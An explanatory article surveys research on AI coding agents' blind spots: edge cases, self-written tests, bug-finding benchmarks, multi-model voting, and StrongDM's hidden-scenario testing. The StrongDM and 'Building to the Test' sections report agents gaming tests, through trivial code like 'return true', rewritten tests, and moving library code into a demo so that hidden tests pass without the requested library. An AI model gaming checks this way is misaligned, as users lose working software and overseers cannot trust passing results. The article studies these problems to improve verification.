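| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17% | 14% | 18% | 86% |

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 28 more tasks with the edge-case reminder, which suggests it could find the edge cases in those tasks but hadn't done so unprompted. It needed the description on most of the other tasks. It may have been unable to find the edge cases in these, or the one-sentence reminder may have been too weak.

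Reminders also made some models less likely to complete the requested change. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate fell from 84% to 70% with self-review, and Sonnet 5's fell from 60% to 45% with the edge-case reminder. In a task from aiohttp, a networking library, the reminder led Opus 5 to avoid the later defect, but Opus 5 also tidied up other code and broke the requested change.

These results don't show that models foresee less than people do. Every defect in the collection got past the developers who wrote and reviewed the original change, so the human score on these tasks is zero by construction. Some of the defects are very hard to foresee. In one task, a library had to run a user's function earlier than before. Such functions often produced values that a program can read only once, and the new order made the library read them twice, so the second reading found nothing. All eleven models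 missed this defect, which took one line to fix.

### Telling an agent what its checks are for

A more specific reminder had a much larger effect in an experiment reported in *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026). Agents wrote programs that played video games or compiled daily reports without further help from a model. They also wrote checks meant to detect changes in anything the programs relied on. The researchers then altered the game or the reporting system so that the programs failed.

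One program played Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers. It checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. In an altered version of the game, the divers swam away. The submarine never reached one, so the check never ran, and the program didn't flag a problem even though its rescues fell to zero.

Checks written by Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol missed 69% of the failures in Seaquest and 95% in the reporting task. Cao and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. The miss rate fell to 6% in Seaquest and 0% in the reporting task, although they had predicted that Codex would keep missing failures. All 16 new Seaquest programs checked that rescues kept happening.

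The paragraph didn't describe any of the failures, so Codex must already have been able to think of suitable checks. Three open models still missed 84% to 100% of failures in the reporting task when given the paragraph, so we can't conclude the same about them. Some models may therefore miss cases because they don't know them, and others because they don't raise cases they do know. These failures came from changes in a program's surroundings rather than from edge cases in its code, so a similar paragraph may help less in ordinary programming.

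Asking for more checks in general was a poor substitute. When the researchers told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 99.8% of unaltered games.

### Luu's experiment with testing techniques

In September 2026, Luu tested whether agents write more correct code when a prompt names a testing technique. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. Luu had used the same task in an earlier comparison of programming languages, where agents had the format's published specification and its corrections but no internet access. The hidden tests cover cases that a reader can fairly easily derive from the specification, so unclear requirements should explain few of the failures.

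The experiment compared 26 prompts and four skill files, which contain instructions that an agent can load as needed. One prompt contained no advice on testing. Most of the others named a technique or a tool, and one just added "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each condition 80 times at each of two effort levels, for a total of about 4,800 runs.

Naming a technique in the prompt rarely helped. No condition did far better than the rest, and the prompt without advice scored above average. Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code it checks, scored below average. Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from the exact ranking.

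The agents' work shows why the prompts made so little difference. Agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the named technique superficially:

- **Formal methods** prove statements about a program mathematically. With Verus, which can prove that Rust code matches a specification, agents proved abstract facts about arithmetic instead of checking their code. One proof assumed three statements and concluded the same three.
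- **Differential testing** runs the same input through two implementations and compares the results. No agent wrote two full implementations, and those that wrote a part twice tended to put the same bug in both.
- **Property-based testing** checks that a stated rule holds over many generated inputs. For the shop, the rule might be that refunds never exceed what the customer paid, whatever the order of refunds and cancellations. With QuickCheck, a library for such tests, 63 of 160 runs checked only one rule.
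- **Fuzzing** agents mostly supplied random bytes, which the program rejected as invalid before reaching the difficult code. In only 10 of 160 runs did they generate random inputs with a realistic structure, and half of these runs found real bugs.

Agents that Luu told to use test-driven development wrote twice as many tests as agents given no advice, but were more likely to fail on a feature that divides data into four streams. They often tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass.

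#### A wrong operator

One calculation in Zstd combines two bytes, each a number from 0 to 255:

```
byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
```

The `<< 8` multiplies the second byte by 256, and 0x7F00 is 32,512 in hexadecimal. Many agents replaced the last plus sign with `|`, the symbol for bitwise OR. Bitwise OR compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 in each position where at least one of them has a 1. It gives the same result as addition only if the two numbers never have a 1 in the same position.

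| First byte | Second byte | Addition (correct) | Bitwise OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32,512 | 32,512 |
| 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 32,512 |
| 0 | 128 | 65,280 | 65,280 |

The two versions agree only when the second byte is 0 or 128. A test with a randomly chosen second byte would expose the mistake 254 times out of 256, but only if the expected result came from the correct formula. If the agent ran its own code and copied the output into the test, the test would always pass. Some agents proved facts about this calculation with an SMT solver and then still wrote the wrong operator. An SMT solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

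This is a local error, because it is one wrong symbol in one line. GPT-5.6 Sol is a recent model and many of its runs contained the error, so the result counts against the claim that coding assistants have largely stopped making small mistakes. Luu found another local error in the same model's code when comparing languages. When the model wrote Zstd in Clojure, it often used a byte conversion that fails for values from 128 to 255. This caused test failures in 36 of 40 programs at medium effort and 5 of 40 at the highest effort. Zstd requires an unusual amount of work with individual bits and bytes, so these errors are probably much rarer in software like the shop's.

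#### Risky areas, weak tests

Agents could identify the parts of Zstd where mistakes were likely. Luu wrote one of the four skill files, and in it asked agents to list these parts, name likely mistakes and find examples that right and wrong code would handle differently. The agents correctly identified bit order as a risk, because a program must read some Zstd data in the reverse of the order it was written. But they did no better than other agents on the hidden tests for bit order.

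In one run, the agent identified this risk, derived the correct behaviour separately, audited its code and wrote a test. The code still read the bits in the wrong order, but the test passed because its input was a palindrome. The bits 1001, for example, are the same in both directions, whereas 1000 would have exposed the error. Luu's skill file scored highest of all the conditions, so its advice may have helped elsewhere, but agents almost never followed its advice to check the work in a fresh conversation.

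In Luu's notes on agentic coding, model-written fuzzers find real bugs in most projects within minutes but miss inputs that even a hasty human tester would cover. Luu suspects that AI companies haven't trained models to test well. Models have become good at making programs faster, where companies can easily create practice problems and measure success. Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, suggests another cause, which is that a tester who generates inputs has to work out what makes an output correct, rather than just copying down whatever the program produced for a fixed input.

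### Finding an input that breaks the code

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the flaw in a nearly correct program. The benchmark contains 173 faulty solutions that models had written to 76 contest problems. Each solution passes between 10% and 90% of the official tests, with a median of 71%, according to a summary by Salesforce, the company behind the research.

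In one setting, the researchers told each of 12 models that the program contained a bug and asked for a test that would expose it. In the other, the model first had to decide whether the program was wrong.

| Model | Exposed the bug when told of it | Recognised that the program was wrong | Recognised and exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 72% | 85% | 64% |
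| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 80% | 48% |
| GPT-5 nano | 52% | 55% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 26% | 40% | 16% |
| Average of all 12 models | 61% | 71% | 50% |

Telling a model that a bug exists is like a general reminder because it doesn't identify the bug. It helped GPT-5 nano a great deal, so that model must often have missed bugs it could have found. It made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6, which failed to expose 29% of the bugs even when told they were there. Those failures are better evidence that the model lacked knowledge of the edge cases.

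The models' main difficulty was choosing an input that exposed the fault. On average, 86% of their test inputs followed the problem's rules, but only 64% made the faulty program and a correct one produce different outputs. When a model found such an input, it nearly always gave the correct expected output.

Gemini 3.1 Pro could write a correct solution to 92% of the problems but exposed only 69% of the bugs. A model can evidently handle a case in its own code and still fail to notice that someone else's code doesn't. An agent with a terminal could find such bugs by writing its own solution and comparing the two programs on thousands of inputs, but VIBEPASS measures only reasoning.

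The 71% for recognising faulty programs in VIBEPASS is not directly comparable with the 53% that Cuadron and Gupta's ten reviewers averaged. The VIBEPASS score covers only faulty programs, so a model that called every program faulty would get 100%. In Cuadron and Gupta's review, half of the implementations were correct.

A bad test can also be worse than none, because a test that misses the bug can lead a model to the wrong repair. When Bansal and colleagues asked models to repair the faulty programs, the models succeeded on average 48% of the time without a test and 42% of the time when they first wrote their own.

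Whole repositories are harder to search than single programs. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents found across repositories with bugs that maintainers had fixed. Agents found fewer than 1% of the fixed bugs when simply asked for an audit, and the best of ten models found 20.8% with a more elaborate setup. The other bugs they reported were generally real, but included more local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, than the maintainers' fixes did. If agents review their own work in the same way, they may be more likely to catch a wrong operator than to notice that the code mishandles a customer who cancels after a partial refund.

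### Tests that models write

To catch a mistake, a test needs an input that exposes it and a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the result is right. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, October 2025) compared property-based tests with example-based tests, which pair chosen inputs with expected outputs.

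The researchers used 16 problems from HumanEval whose official solutions fail on edge cases. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both kinds of test for each. Each kind caught 11 of the 16 bugs, and together they caught 13.

The model's assumptions limited both the example-based and the property-based tests. One function was supposed to return different values for prime and non-prime numbers, but treated zero and negative numbers as prime. The example-based tests included 0, −1 and −7 and found the bug. The property-based tests used only numbers from 1 upwards, so they could never have found it. Another function calculated Fibonacci numbers too slowly. The property-based tests went up to the 100th number and exposed the problem, while the example-based tests stopped at the 35th. Both kinds of test missed a bug that appeared only when one input was 0 and another was 1.

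With only 16 bugs, the comparison can't show that either technique is better. Before counting, Tanaka and colleagues also removed defective tests, including 48 of the 468 example-based tests and 7 of the 146 property-based ones. An agent working alone wouldn't know which tests to remove. The faulty code was HumanEval's own rather than a model's, so the model may not have shared the blind spots of whoever wrote the code.

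*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reviews research in which test suites written by models reflected the errors that models make and neglected the more varied mistakes of people. In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, the best methods for generating tests caught only about 60% of a set of wrong programming contest solutions chosen to be as different from one another as possible.

On larger tasks, models' tests also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from a specification alone, then ran the suites on the developers' correct implementation and on wrong ones.

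| Model | Suites that passed the correct code | Suites that failed wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 69% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 84% |

GLM-5.2's test suites seem best at catching errors, but more than half of them also rejected the correct code. Fable 5's were the most likely to accept correct code, but they also accepted most of the wrong code. The figures for wrong code are rough because they come from only 7 to 20 projects per model.

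An agent's own passing tests are weak evidence that its work is finished. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-written test also passed the hidden tests. When the researchers compared attempts at the same stage, 52.9% of those that ended with a passing self-written test passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those that ended with a failing one.

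Shafique and colleagues saw the same problem when their agents rewrote the build tool `make`. Their version passed all the agents' tests but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Trying to build real software revealed the missing features, which took about another week to finish.

### Whether different models miss the same cases

If different models missed different cases, a team could have several of them write the same program and use the answer that most of the programs give. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tested this idea in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The program receives points from a radar and checks 15 conditions, many of them geometric, to decide whether to launch an interceptor.

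The researchers combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one version. 48 versions passed a screening of 200 random cases. The researchers then ran these on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of their own reference program.

Twenty-seven versions never failed. On 429 inputs, at least two of the others failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

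Most of the shared failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains them too. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but these versions report that they don't.

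Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions are hard but not ambiguous, since the points either fit or they don't. Errors on these conditions are therefore better evidence that many models share a misconception, though the misconception is about a local detail. The versions people wrote in 1986 also shared errors, most prominently in geometric calculations.

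The specification was ambiguous about two conditions that compare angles. A programmer could measure either the angle itself or the rest of the full circle around the point. Both methods give the same answer with exact arithmetic, but the program had to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, which made the methods disagree on very close cases. Some versions written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program and so counted as wrong.

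Majority voting reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. On average, a group gave the wrong answer on 131 of the million inputs, compared with 387 for a single version. Among the groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of single versions.

Much of the drop in the average came from outvoting one bad version that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single versions would have been about 173 failures. Voting couldn't correct the shared misconception about circles. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs, and any group with two of those versions fails on all 419.

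Choosing the right tool would have worked better here, because none of the 11 Codex versions that passed the screening ever failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result for 12 models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Voting brought less than half the improvement it could have if the models had failed independently, and no combination of models did better than the best single model.

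## Scenario testing of AI-written software

In scenario testing, a tester writes a realistic story about someone using the software, plays it out from start to finish and checks the outcome. A tester who knows that customers sometimes get $30 back and then cancel can test for that case, whether or not the AI-written code accounts for it. Testers used this method long before coding agents existed, but it drew new attention in February 2026, when the security software company StrongDM described using it in place of human code review.

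### What makes a good scenario

Cem Kaner, a software testing specialist at Florida Tech, explained the method in *An Introduction to Scenario Testing* (2003) with an example loosely based on real events. A desktop publishing program couldn't place a picture in a small area near the top right corner of the page, and the programmers decided not to fix it. The testers found a mother who couldn't reproduce her Girl Scout newsletter because its logo belonged in that spot, but the company still refused to fix the bug. The testers then found an advertisement for PageMaker, a rival program, with a graphic in the same place. The marketing manager had often boasted that the company's program could do anything PageMaker could, and the bug was fixed within a week.

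According to Kaner, a good scenario tells a story about people and their reasons for using the program. Someone with influence over the project would want the program fixed if it failed the test, and would believe that something like the story will probably happen. The story is complex, usually because it combines several features, and the tester can easily tell whether the program passed.

Kaner lists twelve ways to find scenarios, and most use information from outside the specification. One is to write life histories for objects in the system. For example, an order might go through payment, a partial refund, an exchange and a cancellation. A tester who tried different histories would soon combine a refund with a cancellation. Testers can also study complaints about an older system, watch users at work, run an imaginary business on the software, or consider what a dishonest user would try.

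In Kaner's experience, scenarios often expose design errors rather than coding errors. Kaner recommends them in *Pattern* for finding mistaken requirements, benefits the program fails to deliver, and features that interact badly. Engineers say coding assistants now make similar mistakes, although Kaner's view is one specialist's judgment and not a measurement.

Scenario tests have limits too. If the first feature in a story is broken, the test stops there and can't reveal problems in the later features, so Kaner advises testing each feature alone first. Scenarios also leave much of the code unexecuted. Kaner often heard of scenario-based testing that ran only 30% of a program's lines. Rerunning the same story finds few new bugs, so Kaner prefers to vary the stories and use simpler tests to catch regressions.

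Testers may also accept a plausible but wrong result, especially in a complicated test. Kaner cites Glenford Myers, who reported that tests had already exposed 35% of the bugs IBM later found in use, but the testers hadn't recognised them.

### How scenario tests differ from other tests

Besides unit tests, *An Agent-Based Approach for Automating Behavior-Driven Development* (2026) describes integration tests, which check how components interact, and end-to-end tests, which check the whole system. A scenario test usually runs the whole system too, but it differs from these tests in how the tester chooses the case.

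| Test | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| Unit test | `refund` accepts $30 on a $100 order |
| Integration test | A refund from the support desk changes the total in the order system |
| End-to-end test | A customer clicks "cancel" and gets the money back |
| Scenario test | A customer gets $30 for a damaged item, then decides to cancel |

An integration test could catch the $130 payout if somebody thought to combine a refund with a cancellation. The story makes people more likely to think of that combination because it starts from what a customer might do rather than from the parts of the program.

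Pike (2026), in *Link*, reports that Jenn Cooper, chief technology officer of the software company Forestwalk, argues that unit tests at best keep code consistent locally and can make the whole harder to improve. A scenario test checks only the outcome, so it gives programmers more freedom to reorganise the code but can't detect an architectural error that doesn't yet affect behaviour, such as the split warning messages in FrontierCode.

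### The refund bug as a scenario

A full scenario for the shop could also include a technical fault. Networks sometimes lose messages, so a program that sends a request may never get a reply. The program often tries again after a set waiting time, called a timeout.

| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | Maya has paid $100 for a tea set and has had no refunds |
| Events | A cup arrives broken, and the shop refunds $30. Two days later, Maya returns the set and cancels the order |
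| Injected fault | The payment service sends the $30, but its reply gets lost. The shop's software times out and tries again |
| Expected outcome | Maya has received exactly $100, and the order is cancelled |
| Oracle | A script checks the payment service's list of transfers and the order's status |

Before writing the expected outcome, somebody at the shop has to decide whether the $30 counts towards the full refund. Kaner considers it a benefit that scenarios reveal such unsettled questions.

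Three versions of the code would give different results:

| Version | Payments to Maya | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The original code | $30, $30, $100 | $160 |
| Subtracts earlier refunds, but treats the retry as a new refund | $30, $30, $70 | $130 |
| Also gives both attempts the same identifier, so the payment service ignores the repeat | $30, $70 | $100 |

The middle version fixes the bug from the original example, but Maya still receives $130. The shop's software records a refund only when it gets a reply, so its records show payments of $30 and $70. An oracle that read those records would find a total of $100 and pass the test, so the script has to read the payment service's list instead.

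In a companion scenario, the request could get lost before it reaches the payment service. Software that assumed the first attempt had worked would pay Maya only $70.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, give a sample of the report an independent tester might write about a similar failure. In the example, a payment request times out, the program retries, and the system stores two transactions. The report also lists a case that nobody has checked, in which several servers retry at once.

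### StrongDM's method

StrongDM's software manages who can use which services within a company. In July 2025, three people there formed a team whose rule was to write no code by hand. Co-founder McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's rules eventually banned human code review too.

The team first relied on ordinary tests, but the agents took shortcuts. If a test checks only that a function returns "true" for one user with permission, a function containing only the line `return true` passes, but it also approves every user without permission. McCarthy adds that an agent can rewrite a test in the codebase to match faulty code. In either case, passing tests no longer provide evidence that the software works.

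The team then developed a process with the following steps:

1. People give the agents a starting point, such as a specification, a few sentences or existing code.
2. The team prepares scenarios about how people will use the software. It often stores them outside the codebase, so that the agents writing the code can't read or change them.
3. The agents write the software and connect it to simulated copies of outside services.
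4. Simulated users act out the scenarios, and a language model judges whether each run would probably satisfy a real user.
5. The system feeds some of the results back to the agents, which keep working until the hidden scenarios pass and continue to pass, as StrongDM's *The Principles* describes.

The copies imitate Okta, which manages logins, and five office services, including Slack and Google Drive. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) reports that agents built them from the services' public documentation. The team required each copy to work with the popular software libraries for connecting to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team can use the copies to run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits, and to test failures that would be dangerous to test on a live service.

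Willison visited StrongDM's team in October 2025 and saw simulated employees asking for access to different systems. He links the method to Kaner, but Kaner wanted results that are easy to judge, while StrongDM uses a model to judge them, partly because its own software contains AI agents whose behaviour varies. StrongDM also repeats the same scenarios to catch regressions, which Kaner advised against. Repeating them makes more sense when agents can rewrite large parts of a program at any time, but the agents may learn to satisfy those particular scenarios.

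McCarthy recommends spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model use. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and finds the method far less interesting if it costs that much.

### What a satisfaction score can hide

StrongDM calls its measure of success satisfaction:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all observed runs

The measure suits software that may work on one run and fail on the next, but it is an average over all scenarios. If a team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 960 of the 1,000 runs succeed, satisfaction is 96%. The 40 failures could come from 40 scenarios that each failed once, or from two scenarios that failed every time. If one of those two is Maya's, every customer in her position gets the wrong amount. A team should therefore look at each scenario's score as well as the average.

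The average also weights all scenarios equally. A wrong greeting and a wrong payment each count as one failed run, and a scenario that happens to one customer in 10,000 counts as much as one that happens to every customer.

Some faults appear only occasionally. If a fault appears in a share p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

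For a fault that appears in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Fault appears in | Chance of seeing it in 20 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 99% | 14 |
| 5% of runs | 64% | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 18% | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2% | 2,995 |

Even when testing exposes a fault, a team that only checks whether the satisfaction score is above some threshold could release the software anyway. One failure in 1,000 runs lowers the score only to 99.9%.

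Simulated services let a tester cause a rare event on purpose. If one payment in 1,000 loses its reply, 20 ordinary runs would probably not include a lost reply, but Maya's scenario includes one in every run. The tester still has to plan which events to include, because repeating a scenario without a refund will never reveal the refund bug.

### Scenarios that leave out the same cases

A person or model that forgot a case when writing the specification may forget it again when writing scenarios. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes the same problem for unit tests.

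Models leave gaps when they write tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), coding agents wrote test suites from specifications, and researchers ran the suites on programs with planted faults. The best agent's suites caught 55% of the faults, and four of the six agents caught less than 40%. The agents understood the specifications fairly well, since 88% of their tests were valid on average. But their suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed the faults, such as a refund followed by a cancellation.

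Kaner would look for stories in sources the specification's author didn't use, such as customer complaints or data from an older system. Separating the tester from the programmer also seems to help. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three services and compared tests written by the agent that had built each service with tests written by a verifier that started in a fresh conversation. The verifier caught more of the faults, and the difference was clearly larger than chance would explain. It also pointed out ambiguities in the specifications. Using a verifier from another AI company didn't find more faults.

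That result is encouraging for StrongDM's separation of scenarios from code, but the researchers had added the faults to programs that the builders wrote correctly. A case that the builder misunderstood may be harder for a similar model to find. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment faced mistakes of that kind and did little better than guessing.

Scenario tests are also likely to miss security faults. In *Software factories and the agentic moment*, a Hacker News discussion of McCarthy's post, one commenter doubted that testers would look for certain attacks without an engineer's understanding of the code. Kaner's list includes users who want to abuse the system, but Kaner warns that scenario tests often neglect them.

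### Mistakes by the judge

A satisfaction score is only as reliable as the model that judges the runs. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 runs are good, and that the judge rejects 5% of good runs and accepts 10% of bad ones. It will reject 48 good runs and 36 bad ones, for a satisfaction score of 91.6% instead of 96%. More than half of the failures it reports will be false alarms, and an agent that tries to fix them may damage correct code.

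*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents have more trouble judging results than choosing scenarios. The study gave four agents a written requirement and a program that met it, and asked them to write test scenarios and checks. The checks had to accept every correct version of the program and reject a faulty one that the project's own tests had missed. The best agent succeeded on 63% of 291 tasks.

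| Agent | Caught the faulty version | Rejected a correct version | Judged all versions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74% | 15% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 23% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65% | 21% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 27% | 45% |

The researchers then replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the fault. For Opus 5 and DeepSeek, about three quarters of the missed faults still went undetected, so choosing better scenarios wouldn't have been enough.

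The agents also tended to copy the behaviour of the program they saw. On a sample of 100 tasks, Zhong and colleagues instead showed them the faulty version as the reference, without telling them whether it was right. The share of tasks they judged correctly fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. An agent that saw the shop pay out $130 might write a check that expects $130.

StrongDM's judge gives a verdict on each run rather than writing checks in code, so its error rates may differ. Still, the results are a good reason to write down the expected outcome before anyone runs the program. In Maya's scenario, a script can then add up the payments without a model. A team would need a model only for outcomes that are hard to calculate, such as whether a support chatbot explained the refund clearly.

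### Copies that differ from the real services

If a simulated service behaves differently from the real one, the scenarios test the software against the wrong behavior. Soon after StrongDM published its method, one commenter on Hacker News argued that such differences would make the test results wrong. Another, a former StrongDM customer, doubted that any team could keep the simulated services up to date with the real ones.

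The most dangerous difference is one that lets faulty software pass. Suppose the copy of the payment service ignores a refund request that looks like a repeat, while the real service processes it, as Wix warns its server does. The shop's software would pass Maya's scenario but refund real customers twice.

StrongDM compares its copies with the live services until it finds no more differences in behaviour. This is strong evidence that a copy is accurate for ordinary requests, and a team could repeat the comparison whenever a service changes. The evidence is weaker for rare failures, because copies are partly meant for testing events that nobody can safely cause on the live service, which leaves the team with no live behaviour to compare.

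### Feedback that reveals the hidden scenarios

StrongDM compares its scenarios to a holdout set, which is data kept out of a model's training so that researchers can test the model on examples it hasn't seen. But StrongDM's agents keep changing the software until the scenarios pass. Each round of feedback gives the agents information about the hidden scenarios, so a high score may eventually mean only that the software handles those particular scenarios.

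Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, measured a related effect at Microsoft. They asked agents using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild an interactive data table as a library of components that other programmers can reuse. The 222 hidden tests ran on a small demonstration program. In some runs, the agent could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code.

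| | Tests passed | Runs in which part of the library was missing or unused |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests (6 runs) | 148–189 | 0 |
| Used the test results (11 runs) | 221–222 | 7 |

In another run, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them, and its library passed 161.

In the seven runs, the agent had put some of the table's functions directly into the demonstration program. One agent built no library. To confirm the problem in another run, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns. All 29 resizing tests still passed, because the demonstration program was using its own copy of that code.

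This shows that an agent can pass hidden tests without delivering what the user asked for, even when it can't read or change the tests. Part of the problem was that none of the tests checked whether another program could use the library. A scenario in which a second developer installs the library and sorts a table would probably have exposed the problem. Eighteen runs of one task can't show how often this happens on other tasks.

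A team can limit the leak by keeping a second set of scenarios for a final check and replacing any that it uses for repairs. It can also reveal less about each failure, but Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired more of their mistakes when they received more detail. As a compromise, Sion and April propose giving the builder the exact steps that caused a failure, but never the tests themselves. An agent told that Maya received $130 could fix the bug without learning what else the team plans to check.

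### Who is responsible

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary on StrongDM's method, argues that existing rules assume that somebody has looked at the work. If an access management system fails because of an error no human saw, liability might fall on the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product.

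StrongDM's engineers still choose the specifications and scenarios, so the claim that nobody looked at the work is a little too strong. If they left out partial refunds, that would be their decision, even though they never read the `refund` function. But choosing the scenarios doesn't settle who should pay for a bug that no scenario covered.

Customers would also struggle to judge the software. Stanford Law School points out that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and that software contracts still contain the same disclaimers as they did when people reviewed the code. Vendors could one day offer warranties based on satisfaction scores or on how closely the simulated services match the real ones. A customer guaranteed a 96% satisfaction score would still need to know which scenarios fail.

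Sion and April propose giving whoever approves a release a report on each requirement instead of one overall score. The report would list what the tests confirmed, what they found broken and what nobody checked. Their experiment didn't produce such reports, so it can't show whether they lead to better decisions.

### Company accounts and measured effects

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of StrongDM's full method with ordinary testing. McCarthy reports that the team builds software this way, but gives no defect rates, satisfaction scores or results from a similar project with human review. Willison confirmed on his visit that the simulated services and users existed, but not that the finished software had fewer faults.

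*Instant Software Factories* (2026) reports that in another project run largely by agents, seven incorrect fixes reached users and remained unrepaired. Agents had also written 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the project's automated checks, so they were helping to set the standard for their own work. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether people would have done better.

*From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan et al., 2026) provides the closest controlled evidence. It compares agents building 20 web applications with and without feedback from browser tests. One model turned each application's description into a list of tests, such as posting a product and checking that it appears on the homepage. Another model clicked through the finished application and reported failures for the agent to repair. With sufficiently capable models, this feedback raised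 accuracy by 15.5 to 23.7 percentage points.

The gain is large, but the tests were not hidden from the agents, and many checked a single feature rather than a long story like Maya's. The experiment supports testing the whole application and reporting failures to the agent, but it is not evidence for StrongDM's practice of hiding tests or for its satisfaction score. A less capable model improved only after Liang and colleagues replaced a tester that gave unreliable feedback with a stronger one.
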